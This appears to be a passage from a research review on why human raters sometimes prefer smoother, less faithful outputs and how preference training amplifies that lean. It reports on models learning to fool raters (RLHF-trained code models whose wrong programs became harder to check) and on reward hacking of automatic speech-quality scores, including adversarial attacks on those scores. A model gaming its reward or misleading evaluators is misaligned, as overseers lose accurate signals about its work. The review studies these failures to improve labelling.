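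A study could rule out missed errors by telling raters the right answer. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) showed raters a reference answer next to the two responses. The instructions put correctness first and allowed length, fluency and formatting only as tie-breakers. This is a good way to get accurate labels, but it can't show which response people would choose without those instructions. To test that, researchers would have to show the reference answer and ask only which response people prefer, so that anyone who chose the wrong one would do so knowingly.

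### When raters can check

Human judgements track correctness even in the experiments that found people easiest to fool. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters' verdicts correlated with true correctness at 0.49. Two raters' verdicts on the same program correlated at only 0.63, so a good deal of the shortfall from a perfect correlation with correctness came from disagreement between raters rather than a shared preference for incorrect programs.

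Raters also did better when they had a practical way to check answers. Before the models were trained with RLHF, students who could run the programs judged 69% of them correctly, while readers with three minutes for a long story judged 57% to 59% of answers correctly. The tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A check also helps only with the mistakes it covers. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and training the model on the two easiest official tests lowered their accuracy to 54%.

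Asking raters to look for errors also helps. Hosking and colleagues collected quality scores from crowdworkers who had just marked the errors in each answer. These scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error than scores from people who judged quality alone. Raters who have just marked a factual mistake may feel obliged to lower the score, but their scores still depend more on accuracy.

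Humans were capable of judging the questions that readers faced in Wen and colleagues' study. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, produced the official answers to the story questions.

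## Why raters choose the less faithful output, and when they do not

Readers who had three minutes for a long story didn't have enough time to check an answer, and many raters of sounds and images had nothing to check against. The table compares the main cases so far. "Original" means whatever the researchers measured fidelity against.

| Case | Raters | Question | Original available? | Measure of fidelity | Choice |
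|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing aids in a noisy cafeteria | 60 hearing-aid users | Overall preference, imagining a conversation | No | Words repeated correctly | Less faithful in the loudest noise |
| Speech clean-up software | 92 volunteers | Preference for everyday listening | Yes, as one of the options | Closeness to the clean recording | Usually more faithful |
| Bone scans | 1 physician | Better overall quality | Yes, as the rival image | Similarity to the full-dose scan | Less faithful, but the original was noisy |
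| Liver scans | 3 radiologists | Score for image quality | No | Lesions found | Less faithful |
| Chest X-rays | 2 radiologists | Rating of each version | Yes, unlabelled | Closeness to the original | More faithful, but not significantly |
| Enlarged photographs | At least 15 people per pair | Better perceptual quality | Yes, as one of the options | Pixel error and SSIM; LPIPS and DISTS | Less faithful by the older measures, often more faithful by the newer |
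| Compressed photographs | 15 people | Which is more authentic | Yes | Pixel error; amount of grain | Probably less faithful by pixel error, more faithful by grain |
| Microscope images | 5 microscopists | Which they would rather work with | Only the noisy raw image | Strength and position of edges | Mixed |
| Generated images | Arena users | Better image | None exists | Agreement with the prompt | Unclear |
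| Chatbot answers | HelpSteer annotators | Rating for helpfulness | No | Correctness, equal within each pair | More typical wording, equally correct |
| Answers about a story | 35 readers | Is the answer correct? | Yes, for three minutes | Official answer | Accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers |

The hearing-aid and liver studies are the clearest cases of raters preferring the less faithful output, and in both, raters could not look up the information they were missing. When the options included a good original, people mostly preferred it or had no clear preference. But the studies also differ in their raters, questions and materials, so the table can't show which difference mattered.

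### Noise is visible, but missing detail often isn't

Anyone can see grain in a scan, but a scan that has lost a small lesion looks like a scan of someone without that lesion. To notice the loss, a rater needs the original scan or some other knowledge of what should be there.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, offers a general account of this difficulty. He calls an attribute hard to evaluate if people can't tell how good a particular value is without a comparison. In one experiment, 116 students imagined that they were music majors shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students priced both dictionaries, while others saw only one. These are the average prices they were willing to pay:

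| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

A torn cover is obviously a defect, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Students who saw only one dictionary therefore relied on the cover, while those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries. The $4 difference between the dictionaries when seen alone could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal in their ranking between the two conditions almost certainly was not (p < 0.001).

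Hsee then showed that he could turn the effect off. He asked 202 students to price two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion was better, but only some of them learned that ratings on the market ran from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

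| Information and viewing | Less distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| No range, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, seen alone | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, they preferred the changer with less distortion even without seeing the other one.

Even if noise is like the torn cover and detail is like the number of entries, showing raters both outputs in a forced-choice comparison helps only with attributes on which the outputs visibly differ, and only if the rater knows which version is better. The students could read the number of entries on the page, and they knew that more was better. Raters of images often lack both advantages. If two scans have lost the same lesion, the rater can't detect the loss by comparing them. If only one scan has a faint dark spot,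 the rater can see the difference but may not know whether the spot is a lesion or noise.

Expertise doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar exam. When students saw only the score, raising it from 1,100 to 1,400 raised the average rating from 5.1 to 5.8. When they also knew that 1,100 was the worst score and 1,400 the best, the rating rose from 3.0 to 8.3. Similarly, an experienced radiologist knows how much grain is normal and can easily judge noise in a single scan, but can't know from experience how many small tumours a particular patient's scan should show.

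Scoring outputs one at a time may make the problem worse. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones. People who saw both sets together judged the larger one more favourably. The radiologists in the liver study also scored scans instead of choosing between them. The standard-dose scans resembled the larger dinnerware set because they showed more lesions but had a more obvious flaw.

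But comparison can also mislead. *When two wrongs make a right* studies people's mistaken belief that fuel savings are directly proportional to gains in efficiency. Raising a car from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves 5 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 20 to 40 saves only 2.5. People are more biased when they see both upgrades together, because seeing one at a time makes them less sensitive to its size, which partly cancels their mistake. Seeing outputs side by side may likewise draw raters' attention to a visible difference that has little to do with fidelity, such as a slight difference in sharpness.

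How noticeable a fault is can explain why raters sometimes favor smooth outputs and sometimes reject them. In the hearing and scan studies, noise was the obvious fault. In the photographs, blur was often the obvious fault, and misplaced texture was hard to detect without the original.

But people sometimes choose the less faithful output even when they can detect the damage. In earlier work that Reinten and colleagues describe, listeners preferred more noise reduction than the amount at which they could hear distortion. Neher's listeners controlled the playback of two 30-second recordings, each made from six short stimuli. The method suggests that both recordings used the same sentences, so listeners had a fair chance to notice a word that was clear in one and missing from the other. In a comparison of 3D renderings, raters who could see the reference chose textured versions over smoother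 ones with lower pixel error. Failing to see the damage doesn't explain that choice either, unless the raters judged fidelity by overall texture.

### Is the easier output more likeable?

Raters may also choose an output because it is easier to see, hear or read, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) proposes that the more easily people process an object, the more they like it. It uses this idea to explain why people like symmetry, strong contrast between a figure and its background, and things that are repeated or typical of their kind. The theory could cover both scans and chatbot answers, because removing noise can make a figure stand out from its background and familiar wording is typical of its kind.

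Easy reading might make a statement seem more likely to be true, as well as more likable. The experiment by Hosking and colleagues, described in the previous section, offers a rough test because it included answers written in deliberately simple or complex language. If easy reading made people less critical, crowdworkers should have missed more errors in the simple answers. They marked factual errors at 20% of the researchers' rate in the simple answers and 24% in the complex ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but far too small to rely on with so few answers checked. Assertive wording had a much larger effect, so a confident tone seems to matter more than readability.

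The students who judged computer programs are a counterexample. After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, and students accepted more of them. Ease of reading can't have persuaded the students, although difficulty may have kept them from finding the mistakes.

Hearing research provides another test. Noise should be most tiring for listeners with the least spare working memory, so they should most want it removed. One experiment described in *Working Memory and Hearing Aid Processing* found this pattern, but Neher did not find it in 60 new listeners.

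Studies of aesthetic taste also disagree. In *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, Graf and Landwehr (2017) point out that many experiments link liking to fluency, while others link it to features that are hard to process. In 2014, researchers published two experiments on unpleasant stimuli. The second failed to reproduce the first, and the researchers proposed that fluency amplifies people's reactions instead of always making them more positive.

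Fluency is also hard to test because it can explain almost any choice after the fact. It can explain why raters choose a smooth scan (there is less noise to process) and why they choose a textured photograph (strong contrast and a familiar appearance make it easier to take in). To test it, researchers would have to measure ease separately, for example by timing how quickly people recognise what each version shows, and then check whether raters choose the version that others recognised faster. None of the studies in the table did this, so fluency is a plausible but unproven contributor.

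### Raters answer the question they are given

In most cases, nobody asked the raters which output was more faithful. The exceptions are the people who judged the authenticity of compressed photographs and the readers who judged answers about a story. The other raters judged quality, helpfulness, or what they would like to hear or work with, so choosing an output for its comfort or appeal was a legitimate answer.

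The liver study is the best evidence that raters' judgements depend on the question they are asked. The same radiologists, looking at the same scans, rated the low-dose ones higher on quality but lower on their confidence in the lesions.

Neher's data also suggest that listeners' preferences reflect more than rough guesses about how well they understand speech. Age and hearing loss together explained 28% of the variation in word scores but only 10% of the variation in preferences. The best combination of age, hearing loss and mental tests explained 37% and 15%, respectively. These factors should predict preferences better if listeners were just choosing the setting they thought helped them understand most. But part of the gap may be random variation in the choices. At the noisiest level, where the clearest reversal occurred, Neher's measures explained only 8% of the variation in preferences.

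Even a change in how people give their answer can change the order. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets with similar expected values. One pair was:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
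| Riskier | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They had chosen the safer bet in about half the pairs, but 127 of the 173 students set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 144 never showed it.

These students had a clear preference when they chose the safer bet. They rated its strength 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice. The effect persisted when 14 students played the bets for cash. They chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 32% of pairs, and did the opposite in only 5%. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, so a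 large prize keeps the price high, whereas they have no such starting point when choosing. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report similar reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

Unlike the bone-scan physician's choices, these reversals involve no measure of fidelity, but they matter because researchers often treat scores and choices as interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues, for example, inferred which of two chatbot answers people preferred by comparing separate helpfulness ratings. If annotators had chosen directly between the answers, they might sometimes have picked the other one. The radiologists in the liver study might likewise have ranked the scans differently if they had been choosing one to look for tumours.

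### A 60% majority

A majority verdict can also favour the less faithful output because one group outnumbers another. Suppose 100 people choose between a smoothed recording and a noisier but more faithful one. Sixty of them mainly dislike noise, and each chooses the smooth version 90% of the time. The other 40 mainly dislike distortion, and each chooses it only 10% of the time. If everyone votes once, the expected result is:

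| Group | Votes for smooth | Votes for faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people who dislike noise | 54 | 6 |
| 40 people who dislike distortion | 4 | 36 |
| All 100 | 58 | 42 |

If the researchers keep only the majority verdict, the dataset shows that people prefer the smooth version and omits the other group's preference. Keeping the 58–42 split saves more information, but it can still hide how strongly each person prefers one version. Each person's own choices imply a score difference of about 2.2 in the Bradley–Terry model, in one direction or the other, while the combined 58% corresponds to a difference of only 0.32, a mild preference for the smooth version.

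The result also depends on whom the researchers recruit. If 40 raters disliked noise and 60 disliked distortion, the smooth version would lose with 42% of the votes, even though nobody's taste had changed.

A group of 100 people who all choose the smooth version 58% of the time would give the same total. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two groups. In the divided group, a person would give the same answer twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). In the uniform group, a person would do so 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²), close to the 50% expected by chance.

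Reinten and colleagues did repeat their comparisons, with three rounds for each of the 12 listeners. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings in all three rounds, 11 listeners scored at least 0.78 and the other scored 0.63. Some of this consistency was easy to achieve, because the rankings included recordings that differed only in noise, and everyone preferred less noise. But the scores suggest that the listeners' different reactions to noise reduction were mostly stable tastes.

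Neher found a similar split. His listeners varied least in how much they liked moderate noise reduction, and much more in how much they liked strong reduction or none. The average score for strong reduction therefore combines people who liked it a lot with people who did not. A moderate setting may be the best compromise for such a group, but a test that offered only strong reduction and none could not show this.

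Division among raters doesn't explain, though, why enough of them prefer smoothness to form a majority. It also can't explain the choices in the bone scans, because one physician made them all.

### Which explanation fits which case

The evidence favours different explanations in different cases, and none of the studies rules out every alternative:

| Case | Best-supported explanation | Main alternative |
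|---|---|---|
| Hearing aids | Comfort, with tastes that differ between listeners | Listeners did not notice the lost words |
| Liver scans | Missing lesions were not visible, and the question was about quality | Radiologists sensed the loss but left it out of the quality score |
| Bone scans | The original was noisy | A liking for smoothness itself |
| Enlarged photographs | Blur was visible, while misplaced detail often was not | Natural texture is easier to process |
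| Compressed photographs | Raters matched the amount of grain | Smooth copies may have had more visible block edges |
| Microscope images | One denoiser left visible marks | A preference for realistic texture |
| Chatbot answers | Familiar wording is easier to process | The typical answers were clearer or longer |
| Answers about a story | Readers could not find the errors in time | Confident arguments discouraged checking |

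In the speech-software and chest X-ray studies, people usually chose the more faithful version or had no clear preference, so there is no preference for less faithful output to explain. The evidence on generated images is too incomplete to favour any of the explanations.

No case yet shows whether raters fail to notice a loss or notice it and accept it. If they fail to notice, showing them the original should change their choices. If they accept the loss for the sake of comfort, seeing the original should not change their choices, but being asked about accuracy should. The closest to such a test was the study of compressed photographs, in which people judged quality without the original and then authenticity with it. But the researchers changed the question and introduced the original together, and people tended to choose the grainy version both times, so the result can't show how either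 change would affect a preference for smoothness.

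## How a small lean in the labels changes a trained model, and how to collect better labels

Training can turn raters' modest lean towards a less faithful output into a near certainty, whatever causes the lean. In the smoothing example from the first section, raters preferred the picture with smoothing strength 0.75 to the more faithful one at 0.5 in 73% of comparisons, so a reward model scored it 1 point higher. Suppose an image model initially produces the two equally often. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the smoother picture by exp(1/β), where β again sets the penalty for changing the model. At β = 1, the trained model produces the smoother picture 73% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.25, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the model produces it 98% of the time.

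A smaller lean in the labels can change the trained model just as much if β is also smaller. If raters pick the smoother picture in 56% of comparisons, its reward is 0.25 higher, but the trained model produces it 73% of the time at β = 0.25 and 92% at β = 0.1. Training amplifies a lean towards familiar wording in the same way.

### Why training can help at first and then do harm

The same labels can still improve a model that starts out badly. Suppose the model produces the pictures at strengths 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 equally often. Their rewards are −12, −7, −4 and −3, and the formula gives these results:

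| β | Share of pictures at strength 0.75 | Average reward | Average total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | −6.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 57% | −3.7 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 72% | −3.3 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 98% | −3.0 | 0.62 |

Total error falls at first because training makes the two grainiest pictures rare. After that, training mostly replaces the picture at 0.5 with the one at 0.75, and the error rises again. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

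This is over-optimisation, and the formula for the new probabilities also gives a general rule for when it begins:

change in average fidelity per unit of 1/β = covariance of fidelity and reward

The covariance between reward and faithfulness is taken over the outputs the model currently produces. It is positive if outputs with higher rewards also tend to be more faithful, and further training then makes the model more faithful. Once it turns negative, further training makes the model less faithful. Reward and faithfulness can be strongly positively correlated across an untrained model's outputs and still be negatively correlated among the few good outputs that remain common after training.

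The reward model in this example matches the raters' preferences perfectly. A real reward model makes mistakes, such as overrating over-saturated colours in generated images, and these can make the decline begin sooner.

### Random mistakes and shared leans

Random mistakes in the labels do much less harm. Suppose raters mean to pick the more faithful of two pictures 80% of the time, but hit the wrong button one time in five. The faithful picture then gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the votes. These mistakes pull its share towards 50%, but they can't push it below 50% unless raters hit the wrong button more than half the time. The reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, which a developer can offset with a smaller β.

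Chance also matters less with more votes. The measured share typically differs from the true one by about 5 percentage points with 100 votes, and by about half a point with 10,000.

Collecting more votes doesn't correct a lean that raters share. If a dislike of grain lowers the faithful picture's share of the vote from 68% to 42%, researchers with 100 votes couldn't be sure that raters prefer the smoother picture. With 10,000 votes they could be almost certain of it, and a reward model fitted to those votes would reliably favour the smoother picture.

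Random error is still a problem when votes are few, because a small β magnifies it too. If two equally good pictures happen to split 100 votes 55 to 45, the reward gap is 0.2, and at β = 0.1 the trained model would produce the winner 88% of the time. Across many pairs these errors partly cancel, since the smoother picture wins by chance in some pairs and the grainier one in others.

### The same recordings ranked in three ways

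*Breaking the Quality-Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of label matters. The model extracts one person's voice from a recording of two people talking, using a short sample of that voice as a guide. It processes audio in 560-millisecond chunks, so it can run during a live conversation.

For each recording, the model generated 16 versions of the wanted voice. The researchers ranked the same 16 versions by three criteria:

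- DNSMOS, a neural network that predicts the quality score listeners would give, without access to the clean original.
- Word error rate, the proportion of words that the speech recogniser Whisper got wrong.
- Similarity to a clean recording of the speaker, according to the speech network WavLM.

They paired the top version in each ranking with the bottom one and used the pairs for direct preference optimisation. All three runs started from the same model and used the same training recipe. These are the results for the versions they highlight:

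| Ranking used for training | Predicted quality (DNSMOS) | Word error rate | Similarity to clean voice (WavLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.121 | 12.9% | 0.961 |
| Predicted quality | 3.257 | 16.1% | 0.953 |
| Word error rate | 3.110 | 13.0% | 0.966 |
| Similarity to clean voice | 3.122 | 12.3% | 0.965 |

Training on predicted quality produced the best-scoring speech, but the recogniser got about three more words wrong in every hundred. (Peng and colleagues also give this model's word error rate as 16.9%.) They conclude, illustrating the point with the spectrogram of a single utterance, that the model learned to suppress consonants such as stops and fricatives because their short bursts are scored as distortion. Some hearing-aid users make a similar trade, but a trained model applies it to every listener.

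But none of these labels came from people. DNSMOS predicts human ratings, and actual listeners might have ranked the 16 versions differently or objected to the missing consonants. The word errors also came from a speech recogniser, and people may understand the same damaged speech better or worse than it did.

With β at 0.9, longer training on predicted quality raised the recogniser's word error rate from 16.1% to 22.4% and then 31.6% over three successive checkpoints. Predicted quality fell only from 3.26 to 3.22, so the last checkpoint still scored higher than the starting model, which had scored 3.12.

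With β at 0.3, the word error rate reached 81%, but predicted quality also collapsed, to 1.42. Peng and colleagues call this catastrophic reward hacking. It looks more like a breakdown of training, because reward hacking should have kept predicted quality high. The damage didn't follow β neatly either, since β = 0.1 did less harm than 0.3.

One likely reason is that the labels were too certain. When 27% of votes go to the less popular picture, the training loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1, and those votes stop the gap from growing further. In Peng and colleagues' pairs, the higher-scoring version always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the length of training limits the gap. Developers create the same problem when they reduce people's votes on a pair to a majority verdict, which is a good reason to collect several votes per pair and record how they divide.

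Ranking by similarity to the clean voice gave the best results, and Peng and colleagues say that it breaks the trade-off between quality and intelligibility. The evidence for that is thin, because only one of the 15 combinations of β and checkpoint they tried with this ranking clearly beat the starting model's 12.9%. Two matched it and twelve did worse. The experiment supports a warning about quality scores more strongly than it supports this ranking as a remedy.

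### A speech enhancer that listeners preferred

Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback*, did ask people about the finished model, though its training labels also came from software. Their enhancer removes noise and reverberation from speech. It produced 32 versions of each training example, and UTMOS, another network that predicts listeners' ratings, rated them. The researchers paired the four highest-rated versions with the four lowest-rated and trained the enhancer on these pairs for only 400 steps, with β at 0.1. They tried this training both on its own and combined with the enhancer's original objective of reproducing clean speech.

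| Test recordings | Training | Predicted quality (UTMOS) | Similarity to the speaker's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reverberation | Starting model | 3.91 | 0.691 |
| | Pairs only | 4.21 | 0.651 |
| | Pairs and original objective | 4.17 | 0.667 |
| With reverberation | Starting model | 2.03 | 0.445 |
| | Pairs only | 3.18 | 0.454 |
| | Pairs and original objective | 2.86 | 0.477 |

Training improved both predicted quality and similarity to the speaker's voice on the harder recordings, where the starting model did badly. On the easier recordings, training raised predicted quality but made the voice less like the speaker's. This fits the four-picture example, since a poor model produces some outputs that are bad in every respect, which training can discard. Keeping the original objective recovered some of the lost similarity but slightly lowered predicted quality.

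Twenty volunteers compared the starting model with the combined version on 30 recordings without reverberation, judging naturalness and listening comfort. The combined version received 378 of 600 votes (63%) and won on 23 of the 30 recordings. The volunteers therefore preferred the model that was less faithful to the speaker's voice on average. This is weak evidence of a preference reversal, because the similarity figures come from a neural network and are averages over the whole test set. Li and colleagues did not report word errors.

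### How easily software can exploit a quality score

Developers who train on an automatic score need to know how far it can rise without the speech getting better. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained attacking software to raise a given score by making small changes to recordings. They counted an attack as successful if the score rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one of four independent measures got worse: intelligibility, closeness to the original waveform, similarity of speech features, and a recogniser's word errors.

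| Score under attack | Successful attacks | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 90% | 0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 21% | 0.19 |
| DNSMOS | 14% | 0.12 |
| UTMOS | 6% | 0.14 |

Each figure is an average over five attackers and 500 recordings. Using several attackers matters because success rates against one version of SSL-MOS ranged from 0% to 38% across five attackers that differed only in their random seed.

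A score can be unsafe to train on even if attacks rarely fool it. DNSMOS resisted most of these attacks, but training on it made Peng and colleagues' model lose many words. The attacks changed each recording only slightly, while training can change a model's whole way of speaking. Alavi and Williamson also ran no listening test, and two other quality scores indicated that the changes that fooled SSL-MOS were barely noticeable.

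They then trained a small speech enhancer on SSL-MOS, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its SSL-MOS score rose by 0.26 points. PESQ, an older measure that compares speech with the clean original, fell by 0.23, and the signal-to-distortion ratio fell by 6.1 decibels. NISQA also rose, so a developer who used it as a second check would have missed the damage. The recogniser's word errors barely changed this time. Retraining SSL-MOS on examples of successful attacks reduced the drop in PESQ to 0.03, but the signal-to-distortion ratio still fell by 5.8 decibels.

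Human labels can be better than automatic scores such as PESQ. Alavi and Williamson cite an earlier speech enhancer that researchers tuned to PESQ. It reached a state-of-the-art score of 3.82 but did very poorly in a listening test.

### From human votes to a trained model

Researchers have trained text models on people's votes and measured the models' accuracy. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example by Stiennon and colleagues, whose summariser became significantly more accurate after training on human preferences. Chandna and colleagues' model also became more accurate after training on Arena votes, so training on votes doesn't have to reduce fidelity.

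Preference learning is rarer for audio. Broukhim and colleagues screened about 500 papers in March 2025 and found 30 that applied it to audio, including some that used preferences generated by software.

Face restoration offers a closer parallel to smoothing. Many different sharp faces could produce the same blurred photograph, so a restoration can look excellent but show a different person. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for this task in *DiffusionReward*. They damaged 19,590 face photographs and restored each with three programs. Each original and its three restorations form six pairs, for a total of 117,540. Half of the pairs include the original, which was always labelled the winner. People labelled some of the remaining pairs, and a classifier trained on their choices labelled the rest, using six automatic measures of quality and fidelity.

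The rule makes the labels favor fidelity, but it also overrides any rater who would have preferred a restoration. It may be less useful for training directly on pairs. When Li and colleagues made the clean recording the winner in every pair, their speech enhancer hardly changed. They think this is because its ordinary training already pushed it towards the clean recording.

In *LRPO*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this face reward model to train a restorer called DiffBIR. They added an automatic quality score and a reward for closeness to the original, and also steered the training towards the original photographs. Fidelity improved along with appearance. The structural similarity index rose from 0.678 to 0.702, and a measure of identity difference fell from 35.2 to 31.2. When they left out the steering towards the originals, structural similarity was only 0.681 and the faces acquired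 what they describe as fantasy-like textures.

Some human votes contributed to this restorer's training, and its fidelity was measured, but the effect of the votes can't be isolated. This is because half of the reward model's labels came from a rule, a classifier supplied many of the others, and the reward included closeness to the original. *Bridging Information Asymmetry* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines a reward for appearance with one for keeping the person's identity.

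Peng and colleagues' design could isolate the effect of human votes. Listeners would rank the same 16 recordings twice, first by preference and then by how clearly they could make out the words. Researchers would train one model on each ranking and have new listeners repeat what they heard in each model's output. Any difference in how many words they repeated correctly would then come from the labels.

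### Showing raters the original

In each trial of *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space*, raters saw the degraded photograph and the original above two unnamed restorations. They were asked which restoration was better, based on both whether it matched the real scene, with nothing invented or changed, and whether it looked sharp and natural. One restoration always came from RAESR, the researchers' own program.

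The last two columns of the table are averages over the full test collections, from which the researchers drew 100 photographs for the vote. RAESR has a PSNR of 24.08 (higher means closer to the original) and an LPIPS of 0.301 (lower means closer).

| Rival program | Votes for RAESR | Votes for rival | Ties | Rival's PSNR | Rival's LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-HAT-GAN | 163 | 26 | 26 | 25.56 | 0.311 |
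| DiffBIR | 133 | 55 | 30 | 23.14 | 0.405 |
| SUPIR | 109 | 80 | 22 | 23.40 | 0.409 |
| TSD-SR | 101 | 91 | 27 | 23.51 | 0.294 |

Raters most clearly rejected Real-HAT-GAN, whose outputs were blurrier than RAESR's but closer to the originals by pixel error. Although raters saw the originals, they evidently didn't choose by pixel error, and their votes agree better with LPIPS.

The researchers assumed that showing the original would make people judge faithfulness as well as realism. They had no group of raters who voted without seeing it, so we can't tell whether seeing it changed any votes. The question also combined the two qualities, so we can't tell which one decided a vote for RAESR.

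The study's quality control may also have introduced a small lean. Each person saw three hidden trials comparing RAESR with a plainly enlarged, blurry photograph, and the study excluded anyone who failed more than one. This is a reasonable way to catch careless clicking, but it would also remove a careful rater who preferred blur to invented detail.

The best evidence that access to the original helps comes from Chandna and colleagues' experiment with stories, but they gave the full text to software, not to human raters. The original also has to be good to be useful, and a grainy full-dose bone scan may not be good enough.

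### Asking separate questions

Wu, Liu and colleagues had 12 people compare their trained face restorer with the untrained one, judging fidelity and realism separately. The trained restorer won 61.9% of the votes on fidelity and 72.4% on realism. On the Bradley–Terry scale, its lead was about twice as large on realism (0.96) as on fidelity (0.49). A reward model fitted only to the realism votes would therefore overestimate how much fidelity had improved.

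People gave different answers to the two questions. This doesn't show that either answer is more accurate than a single overall vote would have been, because no rater gave an overall vote. A face's realism may also influence how raters judge its fidelity.

Speech researchers have a standard way of dividing the question. ITU-T P.835, a recommendation of the International Telecommunication Union for testing noise suppression, has listeners rate the speech, the background and the overall sound on separate scales. DNSMOS predicts all three ratings, and Peng and colleagues' results show both the value and the limits of the division:

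| Ranking used for training | Speech | Background | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.541 | 3.752 | 3.121 |
| Similarity to clean voice | 3.491 | 3.837 | 3.122 |
| Predicted quality | 3.606 | 3.908 | 3.257 |

After training on similarity to the clean voice, the overall score was unchanged, but the speech score fell slightly and the background score rose. After training on predicted quality, all three scores rose, but the recogniser missed more words. Separate scales can reveal a trade-off between noise and distortion, but here they didn't reveal the lost words. These scores came from software, and human listeners might have rated the speech lower.

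P.835 also asks for ratings, and Broukhim and colleagues report that preferences derived from independent ratings tend to be weaker signals than direct comparisons. Researchers could still judge speech and background separately but use forced choice, asking which of two recordings has the clearer speech and then which has the quieter background.

In *Beyond Prompt Imitation*, Ding, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured separate aspects of fidelity. They tested how closely a small video generator could reproduce a clip when given different information about it. Providing the first frame closed 53% of the gap in appearance but only 5% to 8% of the gaps in motion. Providing a depth video, which records how far away everything is in each frame, closed 73% to 75% of the gaps in overall and camera motion but only 7% of the gap in colour. A video can be faithful in appearance but not in motion, or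 the reverse, so a single vote on fidelity has to combine the two.

Ten raters then compared 128 pairs of outputs, with the original clip shown beside each pair. They picked the output that reproduced the clip better overall, and did the same for appearance and motion separately. Where a majority preferred one output overall, that choice matched a combined fidelity score in 80.3% of pairs and an automatic attractiveness score in only 49.2%, which is close to chance. So raters can give labels that follow measured fidelity when they see the original and are asked which output reproduces it better. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether asking about appearance and motion separately improved the overall answers.

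### Allowing ties and adding task performance

Raters used the tie option in 105 of 863 judgements (12%) in the super-resolution study and in 32% of trials in the crowdsourced speech test. These figures show that raters want a tie option, but not that a model trained on labels collected with it would be more faithful.

The benefit of a tie option depends on how people choose when they have no preference. Suppose 68 of 100 raters have a preference and split evenly between two outputs, while the other 32 don't care. If those 32 guess at random, the expected result is 50–50. If three-quarters of them pick the smoother output because it looks tidier at a glance, it wins 58–42. At β = 0.1, a model trained on that result would produce the smoother output 96% of the time. A tie option would have kept those 32 votes out of the total, but it can't remove a lean among people who do have a preference.

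Adding a measure of task performance addresses the loss most directly, since it shows whether listeners caught the words or radiologists found the lesions. The evidence that it improves training is mixed. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness, the models became more accurate. Peng and colleagues ranked recordings by word error rate. This prevented the severe damage that predicted quality caused, but it did not lower the word error rate at any of the 15 settings they tried. Neither experiment combined a task score with human preferences.

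The smoothing example shows how such a combination could work. The rater's penalty was three times the remaining noise plus the lost detail, and it was lowest at s = 0.75. If a developer adds a second penalty of twice the lost detail, based on how well people can use the picture, the minimum moves to s = 0.5, where total error is also lowest. If the added penalty is eight times the lost detail, the minimum moves to s = 0.25, and the picture is as far from the original as it was with no added penalty, but too grainy instead of too smooth. To set the weight, the developer has to measure the fidelity of the trained model's outputs, because a wrong weight can't be detected from the votes or the combined reward.
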